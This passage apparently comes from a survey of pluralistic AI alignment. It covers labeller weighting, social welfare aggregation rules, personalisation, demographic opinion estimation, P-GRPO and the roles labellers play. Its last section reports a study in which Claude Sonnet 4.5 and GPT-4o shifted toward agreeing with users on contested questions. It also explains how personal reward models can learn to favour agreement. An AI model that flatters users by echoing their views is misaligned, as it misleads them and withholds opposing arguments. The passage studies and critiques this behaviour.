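Weighting makes the third group count for more without adding any information about it. The estimate of how that group splits between two answers still rests on 50 labels, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points if the split is even. The true uncertainty is larger because those labels come from only ten people. If two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 50 labels give about as much information as 28 labels from separate people.

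The correction also assumes that the ten labellers resemble the rest of their group, and it helps only groups that the developer has defined. If the four people in a thousand who want quoted scripture are spread evenly across the three groups, they have 0.4% of the influence both before and after weighting. If they all belong to the first group, weighting reduces their influence. Population weights therefore help groups that are underrepresented among the labellers, but may not help people who share a rare preference.

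### Different rules, different winners

Suppose the developer now knows how useful each group finds three possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average and the product in the table weight the groups by population share, which for the product means raising each group's utility to the power of its share.

| Answer | First group (50%) | Second group (30%) | Third group (20%) | Average | Lowest | Product |
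|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

The average picks A, max-min picks C and the product picks B.

The average, called utilitarian welfare, gives a benefit the same weight whoever receives it. People who didn't know which group they would belong to, and who cared only about their expected benefit, would choose A. But the average doesn't depend on how benefits are distributed, so maximizing it leads to an answer that is useless to a fifth of the population.

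Max-min suits people who aren't willing to risk ending up in the worst-served group. It also stops a large group from outvoting a small one just because it is larger. But it ignores how much everyone else loses. Choosing C over B raises the lowest utility by 0.1 but lowers the first group's by 0.3, and max-min would make the same choice even if the third group were 1% of the population.

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but for two people the products are 4 and 3, so Nash welfare ranks the equal outcome higher. It is a compromise between the other two rules because it penalises very low utilities while still counting everyone else's. Min-max regret, described earlier, also selects B here.

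These results depend on utility values that comparisons don't supply. If we add 0.3 to each of the third group's utilities, its choices don't change, but max-min now picks B. If we instead triple that group's utilities, its ranking of the answers doesn't change, but the average now picks B. Nash welfare is affected by the addition but not by the tripling, because multiplying one group's utilities by a constant multiplies every answer's product by the same factor. Halpern and colleagues note that the time someone takes to choose may indicate how strong their preference is, which would help with the uncertainty about multiplying utilities but not about adding to them.

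### Rules that need only comparisons

Suppose people always pick the answer they find more useful. In the raw labels, A beats B by 80% to 20%. Population weighting alone is enough to make them tie, because the second and third groups both prefer B. A and B each beat C by 80% to 20%, so their Borda counts are also equal.

Borda favours broadly acceptable answers, but according to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism is that these can be bland and beat distinctive answers that some people love and others dislike. Borda is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer D to answer E. With only these two candidates, D wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If we add a paraphrase of E that everyone always ranks just below E, D still scores 0.6, but E now scores (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that have many similar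 alternatives, though the developer still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

Another rule, the maximal lottery, picks an answer at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities can beat in a majority comparison. It is useful when majorities form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Any single choice would then go against a majority, so the lottery divides the probability among the three. When one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks it, even if the margin is 51 to 49. In the example with three groups, the lottery can mix A and B in any proportion but never picks C, the favourite of a fifth of the population, so randomising does not by itself give minorities a proportional share.

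Halpern and colleagues report a mathematical argument for the maximal lottery. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the rule achieves. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, each person makes one comparison, and η measures how consistently people choose the answer they find more useful. For large η, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2, and the maximal lottery achieves this bound. The Borda winner's distortion is at least about η. This guarantee concerns only average utility, so it is no reason for someone who favours max-min to adopt the lottery.

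A trained model may not follow the rule its developer intended. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, a pooled Bradley–Terry model with unlimited flexibility never scores A below B. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a linear reward model can. Its few parameters have to fit every comparison, and the best overall fit may misrank a pair on which everyone agrees.

### Using the preferences without choosing one winner

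A system that answers people separately can often avoid choosing between A, B and C. If it gives each group its favourite, the average utility is 0.83 and the lowest utility is 0.6, both higher than any single answer achieves.

Gârbacea argues for personal preferences on these grounds, calling personalisation a Pareto improvement. She adds that it respects people's right to set their own preferences and saves them from repeatedly explaining what they want. The case is strongest for matters such as technical depth, where one person's choice barely affects anyone else. For example, a doctor and a patient can receive different explanations of the same diagnosis.

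Gârbacea cites as evidence gains of 15% to 30% over unpersonalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. The studies of real people's choices between chatbot answers found much smaller gains, or none. So the Pareto improvement is only a possibility until a system can estimate people's preferences well enough.

Even a personalised system needs a collective rule. Gârbacea proposes limits that would apply to everyone, to guard against manipulation and against people hearing only views they already hold. Someone has to decide where those limits lie and which differences are legitimate, and people will disagree about that too.

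Offering several answers lets people choose for themselves without the system having to know who they are, but it takes more of their time. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that appear in the list, and validity, the share of listed views that people hold. A longer list can improve coverage while also adding views that nobody holds, which would lower validity. Halpern and colleagues also mention the option of combining the answers into a statement that most people can accept.

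Matching a population's distribution suits a system that is supposed to describe what the population thinks, but it is a poor way to serve an individual. If the system gave everyone A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time, the third group's expected utility would be only 0.21. Always giving B has the same average utility, 0.62, and gives the third group 0.3. Even when the goal is to describe a population, a good overall match can hide an omission. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model misplaces only a tenth of the probability but omits the third answer entirely.

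#### Estimating opinions without opinion labels

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to match a country's opinions without using any survey answers from it. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model picks the demographic attributes relevant to a question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. The program forms every combination of these attributes and estimates its share of the population from public statistics. A language model then removes implausible combinations.
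3. For each remaining group, a language model invents a typical person and several different points of view.
4. A language model predicts how someone with each point of view would answer. The program averages the predictions within each group and then across groups.

In the test, four language models made predictions for 2,088 survey questions and 131 countries. The error measure was Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The new method's error was 12.8% to 24.5% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, which averages the predictions of models trained on different communities' texts. On a subset of health and environment questions, it was 8.4% to 26.4% lower.

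Weighting every group equally, instead of by population share, reduced the error by a further 0.5% to 3% on the full set of questions. This is surprising, because with accurate predictions for each group and correct population shares, population weighting would reproduce the country's distribution exactly. But the predictions weren't accurate, and they tended to be worse for larger groups. The shares were also only approximate, because the method multiplies separate statistics. If 30% of people are over 60 and 20% have degrees, it estimates that 6% are over 60 and have degrees, even in a country where few older people went to university.

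The result is therefore not evidence that equal weights are fairer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that equal weighting depends on how the developer divides people up, since splitting one group in two doubles its influence. Weighting small groups more heavily than large ones gave almost the same results as equal weighting, probably because each group's weight was proportional to 1 minus its population share, which is close to 1 for most groups when there are about 32 per question.

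The method is attractive for under-sampled groups because it needs no labels from them. But its predictions about them come from the language model's training text, which may contain more stereotypes than first-hand views. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the plausibility filter may remove real minority groups. They checked predictions against individual survey records where available. With one language model, the error was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for countries, so some of the groups' errors cancelled out in the national figures.

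Fine-tuning on real survey answers can still do better than demographic pluralism. In a comparison on questions held out from training, the lowest error across all countries was 0.217, from a language model fine-tuned on survey results using other researchers' method. Demographic pluralism scored 0.292 with the same model. It had lower error than the fine-tuning method on the other three models, where fine-tuning was much less reliable.

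#### Comparing rewards within a group

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change how a language model learns from rewards once the preference groups are known. The standard algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt and scores each one by

(reward − average reward of these answers) / (their standard deviation)

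Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The personalised version, P-GRPO, calculates these scores using the average and standard deviation of all the rewards recorded so far for the user's preference group.

Suppose a small group of users is hard to please, with rewards that average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 0.1. Three answers for one member earn rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. GRPO scores them −1.2, 0 and 1.2, while P-GRPO scores them 0, 1 and 2, because the last two are better than the group usually gets. The answers could instead be scored against the rewards of all users. If the other four fifths of users had rewards averaging 0.8 with the same standard deviation, the scores would be −1.8, −1.3 and −0.9, and training would discourage even the best answer.

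The P-GRPO paper argues that GRPO's scoring favours the majority, but in its formula all the answers in a set are for the same user, so GRPO doesn't compare a small group's rewards with a large group's. P-GRPO adds a record of how well the system usually serves each group.

The main test used film-viewing histories from 6,000 people. An 8-billion-parameter language model had to pick the film each person watched next.

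| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO, scored separately by group within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO improved accuracy by nearly four points and narrowed the gap by about one. Wang and colleagues call it the most equitable method, but scoring by group within each batch left a slightly smaller gap. Variational preference learning was almost as accurate overall but nearly doubled the gap, so average accuracy alone would have hidden a large difference in who benefited. P-GRPO's advantage disappeared when the researchers assigned people to groups at random, which suggests that the advantage depends on meaningful groups.

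P-GRPO needs a group for every user and a reward for every answer. In this test, the groups came from an automatic clustering of user profiles. The rewards came mainly from whether the model picked the right film, and none came from people comparing two chatbot answers. The method also doesn't give small groups more weight. It puts their scores on a more suitable scale, but a group that supplies 1% of the training examples still makes up 1% of what the model learns from.

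### What gives a labeller's choice its weight?

The right weights depend partly on why a developer consults labellers. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for them. Labellers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer thinks it is mistaken.

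| Labellers' role | Whom to recruit | What it means if a group is under-sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Nothing is wrong, provided the labels match the designers' judgement |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | The labels may miss harms that only members of the group would recognise |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The estimate is biased, and population weights may correct it |
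| Authority | A random, representative sample | The decision loses some of its legitimacy |

In Coyne's reading, OpenAI's InstructGPT project treated labellers as an extension of its researchers. The researchers preferred applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Selecting for agreement makes sense for this role, but it would defeat the purpose of recruiting a representative sample or giving labellers authority. Coyne also warns that a developer could claim to be following the public's judgement while selecting labellers who share the developer's, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

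If labels are evidence about a community's views, a population weight of 4 can correct the estimate, although it leaves it noisy. If labels are an exercise of authority, weights are a poorer remedy, because they give the ten people from the third group more votes without having given the rest of their group a better chance of taking part. Coyne compares a panel of labellers to a small legislature and notes that some people favour guaranteeing minorities influence beyond their numbers. Majority rule is also easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a reasonable chance of winning others, which someone with rare preferences on most subjects seldom has.

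A practical weakness of the authority model is that labellers have authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Without such an agreement, even a perfectly representative panel is only giving advice, and Coyne acknowledges that developers seldom make one explicitly.

Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions. A medication dose calls for evidence about facts, and offensiveness calls for evidence about a community's views. Whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority. Designers can decide on style, partly because the product is theirs. This conflicts with Gârbacea's position, since she sees some of the clearest reasons to follow each user in matters of style. The two positions are compatible if designers choose to let users set the style, but Coyne's argument doesn't require them to.

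### When the system agrees with everyone

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object that a system can represent a population perfectly and still flatter every user. Suppose 60% of residents support more car-free streets and 40% oppose them. If a chatbot agrees with each resident, its answers match that split exactly, but no resident hears an opposing argument from it.

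The example works because a person with a particular opinion sees a different distribution of answers from the overall one. A test that measures only the overall distribution will miss this problem, even with sampling weights or a fairer aggregation rule. To detect it, a tester would have to ask the same question after the user has expressed support and again after the user has expressed opposition, then compare the answers.

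Personalisation makes it harder to keep a model from simply agreeing with its user. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, as the PRISM-X ratings suggest, a personal reward model will learn to favour agreement, and this will make it better at predicting their choices. Following someone's preferences about length or formality is different from endorsing their opinions, but a choice between answers doesn't show whether the person preferred the style or the agreement.

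Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a system should acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, point out when reasonable people disagree, and change its position only for a good reason. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now older models, tended to shift towards agreement on contested questions and scored poorly on whether they changed their positions for principled reasons.

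The objection doesn't apply every time a system adopts a user's viewpoint. Someone who asks how their own religion approaches grief wants an answer from within that religion, and adding opposing views could be intrusive. Vishwarupe and colleagues also recognise that people may disagree about what counts as a good reason to change position, so a developer who trains a system to resist pressure still has to choose whose standard it applies.
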